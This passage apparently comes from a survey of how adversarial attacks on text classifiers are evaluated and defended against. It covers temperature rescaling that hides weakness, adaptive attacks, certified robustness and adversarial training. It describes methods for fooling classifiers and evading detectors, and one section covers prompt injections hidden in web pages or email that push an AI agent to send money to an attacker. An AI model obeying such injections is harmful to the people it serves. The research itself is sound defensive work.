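Raina and colleagues demonstrated this with a change that could not have made a classifier more robust. They took the DeBERTa classifier of Rotten Tomatoes reviews and divided its raw scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

A $T$ well below 1 pushes the confidence towards 100%, and a $T$ well above 1 pushes all labels towards equal probability. Either way, the label with the highest raw score stays the same. Clean accuracy therefore remained at 88.96%, and every text that fooled the original classifier also fooled the overconfident version. Yet under TextFooler, the overconfident version's accuracy was 54.35%, compared with 17.82% for the original.

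Suppose, for example, that the correct label's raw score is 4 points above the other label's. Deleting an unimportant word reduces the gap to 3.9, and deleting an important word reduces it to 2. With $T = 1$, the classifier's confidence is 98.2% for the full text, 98.0% without the unimportant word and 88.1% without the important one, so TextFooler targets the important word first. With $T = 0.1$, the gaps become 40, 39 and 20, and all three confidences differ from 100% by less than one part in a hundred million. 32-bit floating point rounds all three to exactly 1, so the two words appear equally unimportant.

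Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings for the original and overconfident classifiers and found an average rank correlation of only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They attribute the low correlation to a noisy signal. With two labels, the noise probably comes from rounding. A label's probability always rises with the gap between the raw scores, whatever the temperature, so the rankings would be the same in exact arithmetic.

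The remedy is to undo the rescaling before searching. The evaluator takes a set of labelled, unaltered texts and chooses the temperature $T_a$ that makes the correct labels $c_i^*$ most probable overall:

$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log P(c_i^* \mid x_i; T)$$

The evaluator then runs the attack on this recalibrated copy and gives the resulting texts to the original classifier. Accuracy under TextFooler fell back to 17.82%. The constraints on TextFooler's edits were the same in both runs, so the difference of almost 37 points came entirely from the search.

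Extreme underconfidence disrupted TextFooler much less, raising accuracy under attack only to 20.98%. This gain remained after recalibration but disappeared when Raina and colleagues searched directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best.

### A training method with the same effect

Few developers would rescale confidence to fool an evaluator, but some training methods have a similar effect by accident. One is DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels) adapted from image research. Raina and colleagues found that it raised DeBERTa's average confidence on unaltered reviews from about 97% to 99.97%.

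They traced the overconfidence to a step that scales every training update to the same size. When they replaced it with a rule that shortens only unusually large updates, average confidence fell back to 97.16%. Updates normally shrink as a model fits its training data, and keeping them large probably lets the gaps between the raw scores keep growing. The same step caused overconfidence in ordinary training and in adversarial training with PGD, a gradient-based search.

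| Training of the classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Under TextFooler (%) | Under TextFooler, recalibrated (%) | Under DeepWordBug (%) | Under DeepWordBug, recalibrated (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 88.96 | 17.82 | 17.80 | 20.11 | 20.05 |
| Standard, equal-sized updates | 88.56 | 47.22 | 18.79 | 59.10 | 21.11 |
| DDi-AT | 87.90 | 56.54 | 18.36 | 66.73 | 22.89 |
| PGD, equal-sized updates | 88.59 | 58.02 | 17.73 | 67.02 | 25.74 |

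DDi-AT appeared to triple accuracy under TextFooler, but only about half a percentage point of the gain remained after recalibration, which is well within the variation between training runs. Against DeepWordBug, a few points of the gain remained.

Uncalibrated scores can also lead a developer to choose the worse of two defences. Raina and colleagues tested several settings of DDi-AT against PWWS, an attack based on WordNet synonyms. The version trained with the least effort put into finding adversarial examples scored 61.07% before recalibration and 23.08% after. The version trained with the most effort scored 31.68% before and 29.92% after, so it was the stronger defence even though its original score was about half as high.

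A common shortcut is to reuse adversarial examples made against another model. Raina and colleagues found that this only partly exposed the problem. TextFooler examples made against the standard classifier reduced DDi-AT's accuracy to 52.47%, far above the 18.36% found by recalibrating. The reused examples still lowered accuracy slightly more than TextFooler's direct attack on DDi-AT. Reused examples are normally much weaker than direct attacks, as Jin and colleagues found with BERT, so this result is a sign that the direct search had failed.

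Some gains in robustness remained on re-testing. Raina and colleagues trained with a temperature of 200, which makes the predicted label probabilities almost equal during training. To fit the data, the network has to learn raw scores that are further apart, so an attacker has to shift them more to change the label. After recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83%, compared with 18.79% for the same training at a normal temperature. Under DeepWordBug it rose from 21.11% to 35.18%, and clean accuracy fell by one point. The TextFooler result varied between training runs (±4.57 points), but accuracy rose under all four attacks tested. The improvement is useful, though the classifier still failed on most attacked reviews.

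All of these experiments used encoders, and Raina and colleagues leave open the extent to which larger generative models have the same problem. The two best defences in Wang and Lin's comparison are also worth checking this way, since both change the model's confidence during training.

### What image researchers had already learned

Researchers attacking image classifiers met this problem earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training that left gradients usable, and their claims held up.

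One of the seven, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. This replaces a smooth scale with steps, so a tiny change in brightness usually has no measurable effect. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep accuracy at 80% under attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding did better, at about 50%. The encoding had made the attack used in training too weak, so the classifier had learned from poor examples.

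Other defences altered each image at random before classifying it, which made any single gradient unreliable. One defence's developers had dismissed an attack over many random alterations as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients over such alterations and reduced that defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

They also list symptoms that an evaluator can look for:

- an attack without access to gradients does better than one with full access;
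- a single large step does better than many small ones;
- random trial finds adversarial examples that a guided search misses;
- the attack still fails on some inputs when it may change them without limit.

Thermometer encoding showed the first symptom in its developers' own results. Adversarial examples made using another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

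Athalye and colleagues concluded that a defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. The advice spread quickly but was harder to follow than it seemed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way grew from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

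The usual mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without redesigning it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so they argue that nobody can automate adaptive testing. Recalibration is a partial exception, since an evaluator can apply it to any classifier whose raw scores are accessible. But it removes only one kind of obstacle, so a classifier that passes could still be disrupting the attack's search in another way.

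Re-tests of language-model defences in 2025 followed the same pattern. Stronger attacks defeated most of the defences that had looked robust in their original evaluations. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade of research on defences as a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break one proposal after another. According to the paper, no defence yet combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale to the systems now in use.

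### Testing the model from several sides

An adaptive test answers whether a particular defence works. A developer choosing between two classifiers may have a broader question, such as which kinds of altered text each one handles badly. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, argue that the usual practice of picking one attack and reporting one score is a poor way to answer it. Their toolkit, RobTest, tests a model on eight kinds of change:

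- typing errors, lookalike characters and misspellings that sound the same;
- synonyms, words that fit the context and changed word endings;
- rearranged sentence structure and irrelevant text added at the end.

RobTest makes at least 100 altered versions of each text at each level of editing. It reports the average share of versions that the model labels correctly, which suggests how well the model copes with accidental typing errors. It also reports the share of texts for which the model labels every version correctly, which suggests how well it withstands an attacker who keeps trying. The two scores can differ widely. With typing errors in about 5% of the characters, a RoBERTa classifier of SST-2 film reviews labelled 90.1% of the versions correctly on average, but it labelled every version correctly for only 35.5% of the reviews.

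Chen and colleagues made those versions by fixed rules, without using the classifier's output. They also ran a guided test that used confidence scores to choose which words to misspell. Its altered versions did more damage on average, reducing accuracy to 71.7%, but the classifier's worst-case score was 66.3%, much higher than the 35.5% from blind trial. They suggest that the guided search was too narrow because it changed only the most influential words. Athalye and colleagues list random trial beating a guided search as one of their symptoms, but here it happened without any defence in place.

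Another advantage of a test based on fixed rules is that rescaling a model's confidence can't affect it. The original DeBERTa and the overconfident version would get the same score, because they assign the same label to every text. Rescaling also can't affect attacks that use only the final label, such as LBA.

RobTest keeps many visible changes on purpose. Chen and colleagues point out that a filter for unnatural text might discard a review containing "takke" in place of "take", although real people make such mistakes and readers understand them. They control validity by giving more weight to lightly edited texts. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ are a model's scores from the heaviest editing to the lightest, the final score is $V_n$, where $V_1 = \theta_1$ and

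$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

With their choice of $\beta = 0.5$, the lightest level of editing contributes half of the final score. (They recommend a smaller $\beta$ to emphasise heavy editing in high-stakes uses, but in this formula a smaller $\beta$ does the opposite.)

The weighting works better for typing errors than for synonyms. Human annotators accepted 96% of the texts with deliberate typing errors at the 5% level and 6% at the 50% level, so light editing is a good guide to validity for this kind of change. They accepted only 44% of the texts with synonyms even at the 5% level, so a model's score on synonyms still includes many texts whose meaning has changed.

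RobTest checks a model more broadly than a single attack does, but it runs the same eight tests on every model. A developer could build a defence that happens to pass all eight but fails against an attack designed for it, so RobTest can't replace that kind of attack.

### Proofs by interval bounds

A classifier that withstands even a very good attack may still fail against a stronger one. Certified robustness methods avoid this problem by proving that no alteration within a stated set can change the classifier's label.

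One way to do this is to calculate with intervals. Take a very simple classifier that gives each word a number, adds the numbers and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. The review is "funny, warm film", and the attacker may use these synonyms:

| Word and its number | Permitted synonyms | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| funny, 2.0 | amusing 1.4, comical 0.9 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| warm, 1.2 | tender 0.8, cosy 0.3 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
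| film, −0.4 | movie −0.6 | −0.6 to −0.4 |

Adding the lower ends gives 0.6, and adding the upper ends gives 2.8. The total is above zero for every combination, which certifies the review as positive without testing all 18 versions. If the list also allowed "flick", with a value of −1.5, the lower end of the total would drop to −0.3 and the proof would fail. In this case, "comical, cosy flick" would also be a real attack.

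In a neural network, the same calculation passes intervals through every layer, and the proof can fail even when no attack exists. Suppose two units both carry the value of "funny", and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent, so it calculates a range from $0.9 - 2.0 = -1.1$ to $2.0 - 0.9 = 1.1$. This excess width builds up from layer to layer until the intervals barely constrain the label.

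Developers can train a network to keep its intervals narrow, but this may lower clean accuracy. In their comparison of defences, Shen and colleagues tested this method, called interval bound propagation. It lowered a small network's clean accuracy from 88.7% to 78.6% on long film reviews and from 92.3% to 89.4% on news topics. The loss on film reviews is far larger than with most defences that come without a proof. The network was still 65.0% accurate on film reviews altered by TextFooler, compared with 2.3% after normal training, though these figures come from an attack and are not certified. Shen and colleagues did not apply the method to BERT because earlier work had found BERT too hard to verify with tight bounds.

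### Proofs by random deletion

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly changed copies of a text and outputs the most common label, which avoids calculating through the network. One version deletes each word with probability $p_{\text{del}}$. Sample Shielding also classifies random parts of a text and takes a vote, but proving robustness requires working out how many votes an attacker could change.

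Suppose the attacker replaces $r$ words. If the random deletion happens to remove all of those positions, nothing is left of the attack, and the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen without it. This happens with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$. In all other cases, the proof assumes the worst. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the resulting bound, where $p_y(x)$ is the share of votes for label $y$ on the original text and $p_y(\bar{x})$ is the share on the altered one:

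$$p_y(\bar{x}) \geq p_y(x) - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^r$$

If the right-hand side is above 0.5, label $y$ must still win the vote. With 98% of the votes on the original text and a deletion rate of 90%, label $y$ keeps at least $0.98 - 1 + 0.729 = 0.709$ of the votes after three words are replaced, so it still wins. The next table gives the largest number of replacements the bound covers at different deletion rates, again assuming that label $y$ gets 98% of the votes on the original text.

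| Words deleted (%) | Words left of 20, on average | Words left of 200, on average | Replacements covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 70 | 6 | 60 | 1 |
| 90 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 95 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

A useful guarantee requires deleting most of the text. This may work for a long review that repeats its opinion, but a classifier is unlikely to reach 98% agreement from two random words of a short one. This kind of proof also covers little of Sample Shielding's measured robustness. The defence keeps 30% of the words, which corresponds to the 70% row and could guarantee robustness against about one replacement, while the attacks in its tests changed about 21 words per review.

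*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of length by letting the deletion rate depend on the text. Its proof covers edit distance, the smallest number of inserted, deleted or replaced words (strictly, tokens) that turns one text into another. In practice, a program can only estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability rather than with certainty.

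They report little or no loss of clean accuracy compared with earlier smoothing methods. The median number of texts covered by the guarantee grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This could correspond to only about five more replaced words, because the number of possible texts rises extremely fast with each edit. In a 200-word text with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 6 million ways to replace one word and about $6 \times 10^{31}$ ways to replace five.

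Smoothing can also replace words instead of deleting them. *CluCERT* (2025) substitutes words of similar meaning, so that the classifier votes on texts that still make sense.

### What a certificate covers

A proof removes the first of the two errors of measurement described earlier, the error from a weak search. Let $C$ be the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and with a proof covering every text in the permitted set $S(x)$. Then

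$$C \leq A_{\text{robust}} \leq M$$

where $M$ is the accuracy measured under any attack restricted to the same set. If a defence has a certified accuracy of 40% and an accuracy under attack of 60%, its true robust accuracy lies between them. Disrupting the search can raise $M$ but has no effect on $C$. Reporting both numbers would show how much of a defence's apparent robustness is still unproven.

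The second error, a poorly chosen set, remains. Interval bounds over synonyms cover only swaps to listed words, each in its original position. In the example above, the proof covers "amusing, tender movie" but not "a film that is funny and warm". The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rephrases the sentence, even though readers would give both versions the same label.

Edit distance doesn't reliably track changes in meaning. Changing "good" to "bad" is a single edit, so a classifier certified against one edit has to wrongly give "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label. Conversely, a full rewrite like those Llama produced in Pfründer and colleagues' experiment can change dozens of words while keeping the meaning, and a certificate for six replacements would not cover it.

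Recent papers are fairly open about these limits. *CertMoE* (2026) extends certification to language models that send each token through only some of their parts. A proof for such a model must also account for whether an edit could change which parts a token passes through. The paper warns against reading its results as robustness to arbitrary text attacks. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies a safety classifier that reads a written prompt and an image together. Randomly replacing words throughout the prompt can change its meaning and lowers accuracy, so the certificate covers only words added at the end, which leaves the main prompt intact. This makes the proof easier to obtain, but it no longer covers edits to the middle of the prompt.

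Attackers have adapted to certified defences too. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions the Shadow Attack, designed for certified image classifiers. A correct proof holds for every change in the set it covers, so an attack on a certified classifier has to use changes outside that set.

### Search strength and stealth

An attack's search is strong if it reliably finds adversarial examples that exist within its constraints. Whether a reader or filter would notice those examples depends mainly on which changes the constraints allow, so a strong attack can still be easy to notice. In Shen and colleagues' tests, TextFooler was usually the strongest attack but the easiest to detect.

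Whether the constraints or the search affects the result more seems to depend on whether the classifier has a defence that disrupts the search. In Morris and colleagues' comparison on an undefended BERT, the constraints made far more difference than the search. On the overconfident DeBERTa, a better search reduced accuracy from 54.35% to 17.82% with TextFooler's constraints unchanged.

Making the attack stealthier would not have solved that problem. BAE chooses more natural words than TextFooler, but the overconfident DeBERTa also looked more robust against BAE, with an accuracy of 37.71% instead of 31.39%. Recalibration removed this gain as well. Conversely, a better search does not make TextFooler's output less conspicuous, so the recalibrated result does not show whether an input filter would catch it. If the defence includes such a filter, the search has to target the filter and the classifier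 together. Tramèr and colleagues describe one way to do this for images, in which the attacker makes the network's internal representation of the altered input resemble that of an ordinary input from another class, so that many detectors do not flag it.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence has gained no robustness if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. This holds for an attacker with a private copy of the classifier, but a slower attack on a live service can require more queries, which the operator could notice. Raina and colleagues consider this risk for their own methods. Searching directly for the best temperature requires many similar queries that a provider could detect and block, while ordinary recalibration needs only the classifier's output on unaltered texts. A defence that slows the search may therefore have some value if the operator monitors traffic,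 but its developers should state the number of queries at which it stops working.

A fair test can combine both qualities by first setting the constraints at the level of stealth the expected attacker needs, then running the strongest adaptive search within them. Strict constraints can make the search easier. If only five words in a text have acceptable substitutes, and each has two, there are $3^5 = 243$ versions including the original, compared with 60 million in the earlier example. An evaluator can run all 243 through the classifier, so the result no longer depends on the search.

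## Training experiments: do more realistic attacks produce better defences?

Developers also use attacks to build defences, through adversarial training, which gives them a second reason to want attacks that are harder to notice. A conspicuous attack makes a finished defence look stronger than it is, and it may also waste the training by teaching the classifier to resist alterations that a careful attacker would never make.

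Let $R(A \to B)$ be the robustness to attack $B$ of a classifier trained on attack $A$. If realistic attacks do produce better defences, then

$$R(\text{realistic} \to B) > R(\text{crude} \to B)$$

for a realistic attack $B$ that neither classifier met in training. If $B$ were one of the training attacks, a gain might only mean that the classifier had learned that attack's habits. The two kinds of training must also cost the same. Realistic attacks are usually slower, and a developer could spend the time saved by a crude attack on making more examples.

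### Misspellings or synonyms

Dyrmishi and colleagues came close to this test in their 2022 study, which also ran both attacks through a proofreading tool. They trained DistilBERT classifiers on film reviews, offensive and inoffensive tweets, and news topics, first for one epoch (a full pass through the training texts) on unaltered texts, then for four epochs on altered texts only. Some classifiers trained on misspellings from DeepWordBug, the crude attack, and others on word substitutions from TextFooler, the realistic one. The researchers then attacked all the classifiers with TextFooler and with PWWS, which was not used in training.

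| Dataset | Trained on | Clean accuracy (%) | Still correct under TextFooler (%) | Still correct under PWWS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | Unaltered texts only | 83.68 | 5.49 | 12.22 |
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | 83.40 | 9.34 | 19.57 |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 80.49 | 17.72 | 27.51 |
| Offensive tweets | Unaltered texts only | 81.04 | 11.56 | 18.45 |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | 77.11 | 19.20 | 28.01 |
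| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 78.47 | 43.21 | 44.95 |
| News topics | Unaltered texts only | 89.60 | 16.07 | 32.37 |
| News topics | DeepWordBug | 89.80 | 17.29 | 39.87 |
| News topics | TextFooler | 89.90 | 26.14 | 45.72 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues call the last two columns robust accuracy. They appear to leave out texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. For example, 16.07% is 144 of the 896 news texts it had labelled correctly. Across all the tweets, accuracy under PWWS was 15.0% with no adversarial training, 21.6% after training on DeepWordBug and 35.3% after training on TextFooler.

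TextFooler was the better training attack in all six comparisons. The paper gives the gap as "up to 16.94%", which is the difference in percentage points for tweets under PWWS. Its table shows a larger gap of 24.01 points for tweets under TextFooler, but one of the two classifiers in that comparison had been trained on TextFooler. The PWWS figure is therefore the fairer one, although the gap under PWWS was smaller on film reviews (7.94 points) and news (5.85 points).

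The result also holds when roughly equal time is spent making examples. DeepWordBug took 0.15 seconds per example and TextFooler took 0.7, so DeepWordBug can make 4.7 times as many in the same time. Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the training with DeepWordBug from 5 epochs to 20, which they count as four times as many examples. If only the first epoch used unaltered texts, as in the shorter training, there were 19 epochs of altered texts instead of 4. Making the examples would then have taken 2.85 seconds per training text, compared with 2.8 for TextFooler. The longer training didn't help. Robustness rose and fell from epoch to epoch but never reached the level that TextFooler had given in five epochs.

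### Realism or resemblance

This experiment confounds how realistic an attack is with the kind of edit it makes. TextFooler and PWWS both replace whole words, while DeepWordBug changes characters. Training on TextFooler may have worked better because its edits resemble those of PWWS, rather than because they are more realistic. Separating the two explanations would require training on a crude attack that also replaces whole words.

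Other defences suggest that resemblance between the training text and the attack matters a good deal. Hauser and colleagues' augmentation and SP-Defense both trained classifiers on word replacements chosen with little regard for meaning, and the resulting text would not look natural to a reader. Both still usually made classifiers harder to fool with word-substitution attacks.

TextFooler is also less realistic than the label "realistic" suggests. Dyrmishi and colleagues count synonym attacks as realistic because they respect all four constraints that Morris and colleagues defined. But Morris and colleagues' table lists the constraints each kind of attack is supposed to satisfy, and their tests found that TextFooler often fails to satisfy them. According to the same table, character-changing attacks are supposed to satisfy every constraint except grammaticality. A reader will probably understand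 "pKorly executed comedy" as "poorly executed comedy", whereas replacing "poorly" with "faintly" changes the meaning. In the later study with 378 readers, people suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts.

The experiment compares an attack that a spelling checker catches with one that it mostly misses. It doesn't test training on attacks that people fail to notice.

### Direction, distance and spread

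Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the classifier. Its last hidden layer turns each text into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. An attack moves that point. They compared the attacks in three ways.

They first compared the directions of the shifts. For each text, they computed the cosine of the angle between the shift caused by DeepWordBug and the shift caused by TextFooler. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. It averaged 0.89 on film reviews and 0.92 on tweets, so the two attacks push texts in nearly the same direction.

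For distance, they defined a measure called aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two points, $\hat{x}$ is the altered text, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest unaltered text that the classifier correctly assigns the attacker's target label. A value of 1 means the attack moved the text as far as its nearest neighbour with the other label. The two attacks again had similar values, with DeepWordBug at 0.90 and TextFooler at 0.84 on film reviews, and 0.78 and 0.80 respectively on tweets.

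The attacks' examples differed in spread, which Dyrmishi and colleagues measured by adding up the distances from each attack's examples to their common centre. TextFooler's total was 71.7% higher than DeepWordBug's for positive film reviews and about twice as high for offensive tweets. The researchers suggest that DeepWordBug gives partial protection because it moves texts in the right direction and about the right distance, but leaves gaps because its examples cluster in a few regions.

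The measure of spread is a sum of distances, so it grows with the number of examples. An attack that succeeds more often gets a higher total even if its examples are no more scattered. An average distance would avoid this problem. The difference is also small, about 6%, for tweets that were not offensive.

Two experiments outside text show how much the value of crude examples can vary. One used a classifier that detects network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), and the other used a classifier that detects malicious Windows programs. The crude attack in both was PGD, which here changes the numbers describing the traffic or program without checking that any real traffic or program could match them. The realistic attack on the botnet classifier was FENCE, which obeys rules such as the minimum packet size. For the Windows classifier it was AIMED, which edits the program file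 and runs it to check that it still works.

| Task | Attack in the test | Correct without hardening (%) | After training on PGD (%) | After training on the realistic attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | FENCE | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Malicious programs | AIMED | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

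For botnets, training on the crude attack, PGD, was enough to defend fully against the realistic one, FENCE. PGD also ran about eight times as fast, and training on it did less harm to performance on ordinary traffic. Both attacks relied mainly on one feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, and moved examples in similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.88 to 0.97. Dyrmishi and colleagues also call the two attacks similarly aggressive, but on two of the three botnets FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD did, so direction seems to explain PGD's success here better than distance does.

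For malicious programs, PGD was almost useless. The cosine was only 0.39, and AIMED's aggressiveness was 42.26, compared with 0.02 for PGD. Using 6,000 crude examples instead of 1,500 made no difference. MoEvA2, a partly realistic attack, didn't help either, even though it satisfied every constraint the researchers had written down for these files and took 36 seconds per example, nearly as long as AIMED's 45.

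In these two tasks, however, the realistic attack in the test was the same one used in training. Only the text experiment included a realistic attack that was new to every classifier.

### 7,382 examples against 825

Morris and colleagues avoided the mismatch between characters and words by comparing two attacks that both replace words, TextFooler and TFAdjusted. Readers find TFAdjusted's texts harder to spot. The researchers ran both attacks on the 9,595 film reviews in a training set and got 7,382 adversarial examples from TextFooler and 825 from TFAdjusted. They added each set of examples to a separate copy of the original reviews and fine-tuned BERT on each copy for ten epochs, repeating the training with five random seeds.

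They then attacked the classifiers with both TextFooler and TFAdjusted, starting from 1,000 test reviews. Training on either method's examples had not significantly changed robustness. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered clean accuracy, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it.

The unequal numbers make it hard to tell from this result whether more realistic examples produce better defences. TFAdjusted's 825 examples made up about 8% of its training set, while TextFooler's 7,382 made up about 43% of its own. TFAdjusted's examples could have been good enough to make up for their smaller number, or there could have been too few of them to have an effect. Training on a random 825 of TextFooler's examples would have been a fairer comparison. But a shortage of examples can't explain why TextFooler's full set failed to help.

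The shortage of examples is also a drawback of realistic attacks. TFAdjusted succeeded on 8.6% of the reviews, so at that rate a developer would need about 86,000 reviews to collect 7,382 examples. A comparison at equal effort would have to count the failed attempts.

The two teams got different results from training on TextFooler itself. On the same kind of film reviews, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that this training raised the share of attacked texts still labelled correctly from 5.49% to 17.72%. One likely reason for the difference is that they made new examples in every epoch, whereas Morris and colleagues added a fixed set once. A classifier gains little more from a fixed set once it has learned it, but repeating the attack finds the errors that remain.

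Chance may also have contributed to these results. Morris and colleagues saw large differences in robustness between random seeds, and even between epochs of the same run. They suggest that TextFooler's developers, who had reported a benefit from such training, may have trained only one model on each set. Dyrmishi and colleagues also give only one figure per classifier. Chance alone could explain the 6-point gap on news, but is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap on tweets.

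### Training on text written by language models

Language models can write more natural attacks than TextFooler, and researchers have begun to train classifiers on them. Much of this work doesn't test whether more realistic attacks produce better defences, because the attacks in the test are of the same kind as those in training. In *CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a detector judges a news story together with its readers' comments, and the attacker adds misleading comments written by language models. Adversarial training raised the detector's F1-score on one Chinese dataset from 0.792 to 0.945. The same three models wrote the comments for training and testing, and the paper acknowledges that it did not exhaustively test comments from other models. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025) has a similar design. Its detector of low-quality news sites scored an F1 of 49% on articles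 rewritten by a language model, and improved as the researchers added such articles to the training data.

Training a classifier on an attack doesn't always protect it from that attack. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a contest in which teams built detectors of machine-written text and had the code for every attack. The detectors easily handled inserted spaces and deleted articles (such as "the"), but scored only 60.6% on paraphrases, 61.3% on synonyms and 49.2% on lookalike letters. A program can undo lookalike letters before classification, so this simple repair is a better defence against them than training.

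Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, come closer to the comparison needed. Their classifier looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or email to make an AI agent do something harmful, such as send money to the attacker. It labels each sentence malicious or benign, and the agent sees only the benign ones. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

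$$(1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{unaltered}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{altered}}$$

A higher $\alpha$ puts more weight on altered injections, which usually improves security but removes more harmless text. The altered injections came in two versions. The crude version shifts the numbers that represent a sentence, so the result may not match any possible sentence. In the realistic version, a language model paraphrases the injected instruction.

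Liu and colleagues tested the classifiers against attacks that adapt to each defence and that were held out of training. Training on either paraphrases or the crude examples helped, and paraphrases tended to do "somewhat better". This modestly supports the claim that more realistic attacks produce better defences, but the paraphrases took more resources to make. The crude examples were also an extreme case, because they weren't text.

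Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, trained a fake-news detector against a small language model and tested it on fakes written by a different model, GPT-5.3 Instant. In training, the small model rewrote real articles to include false facts, and the detector, a DeBERTa classifier, learned to spot the rewrites with the help of related news stories. After each round, the small model received a critique of what gave its articles away, along with an example that had succeeded, and tried again. The scores below are the percentage of pairs, each with one real and one fake article, in which the detector rated the real one as more likely to be real. Guessing would score 50%.

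| Writer of the training fakes | Fixed writer, trained once | Fixed writer, five rounds | Writer that adapts, five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.76 | 63.88 | 69.20 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 65.94 | 63.15 | 69.35 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.90 | 66.52 | 69.59 |

The adaptive writer produced the best detector each time, by 3 to 5 points over the better of the two alternatives. All three methods used 2,500 fakes, but the adaptive one needed extra resources for the critiques and the updates to the writer. The gain also can't be attributed to realism alone, because the adaptive writer targeted the detector's current weaknesses.

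Another test by Ma and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of realism. They gave each of the three writers real articles as models of journalistic style and left the detector's setup unchanged. The detector's score on the main benchmark rose by 2.2, 9.8 and 3.6 points, depending on the writer. They didn't repeat this test with GPT-5.3 Instant, measure the variation between training runs or ask people whether the articles had become more convincing.

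Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, searched for rewriting instructions, such as a request for a more objective tone, that made a detector's predictions close to random. They trained the detector on the rewritten articles and tested it on articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in the style of CNN, the *National Enquirer* and two other publications. The method beat its rivals, but the test was not entirely new to the detector, because the search for training instructions started from a set published in the same earlier paper as the test instruction.

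### Evidence that crude or mixed examples are enough

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* provides the clearest counter-evidence. Its models score texts instead of labelling them, and include reward models as well as the retrievers and rerankers that choose passages for a search engine. The researchers trained each kind of model with different attacks at several strengths, then measured how many edits an attacker needed when replacing words with ones that a language model predicted would fit. The table gives the rank correlation between the strength of training and robustness to these fairly natural edits, where 1 would mean that stronger training always helped.

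| Trained on | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude edits to characters and words | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Word swaps chosen with gradients (HotFlip) | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrases by a language model | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The paraphrases were the most natural training texts, but they helped least. The crude edits included deleted, repeated and swapped words, so resemblance to the test attack may again matter more than realism. Also, nobody had selected the paraphrases for their effect on the model, and training on paraphrases that a model already handles well does little to improve it. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), an audit of tools that disguise machine-written text, similarly reports that paraphrasing guided by a detector evades even robust detectors, while plain paraphrasing can make text easier for one detector to flag.

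The gains from training on crude edits were limited too. With a budget of 512 steps, the natural word swaps still succeeded against over 90% of texts for all three kinds of model. For reward models, medium-strength training on crude edits raised the average number of attack steps from 49 to 71.

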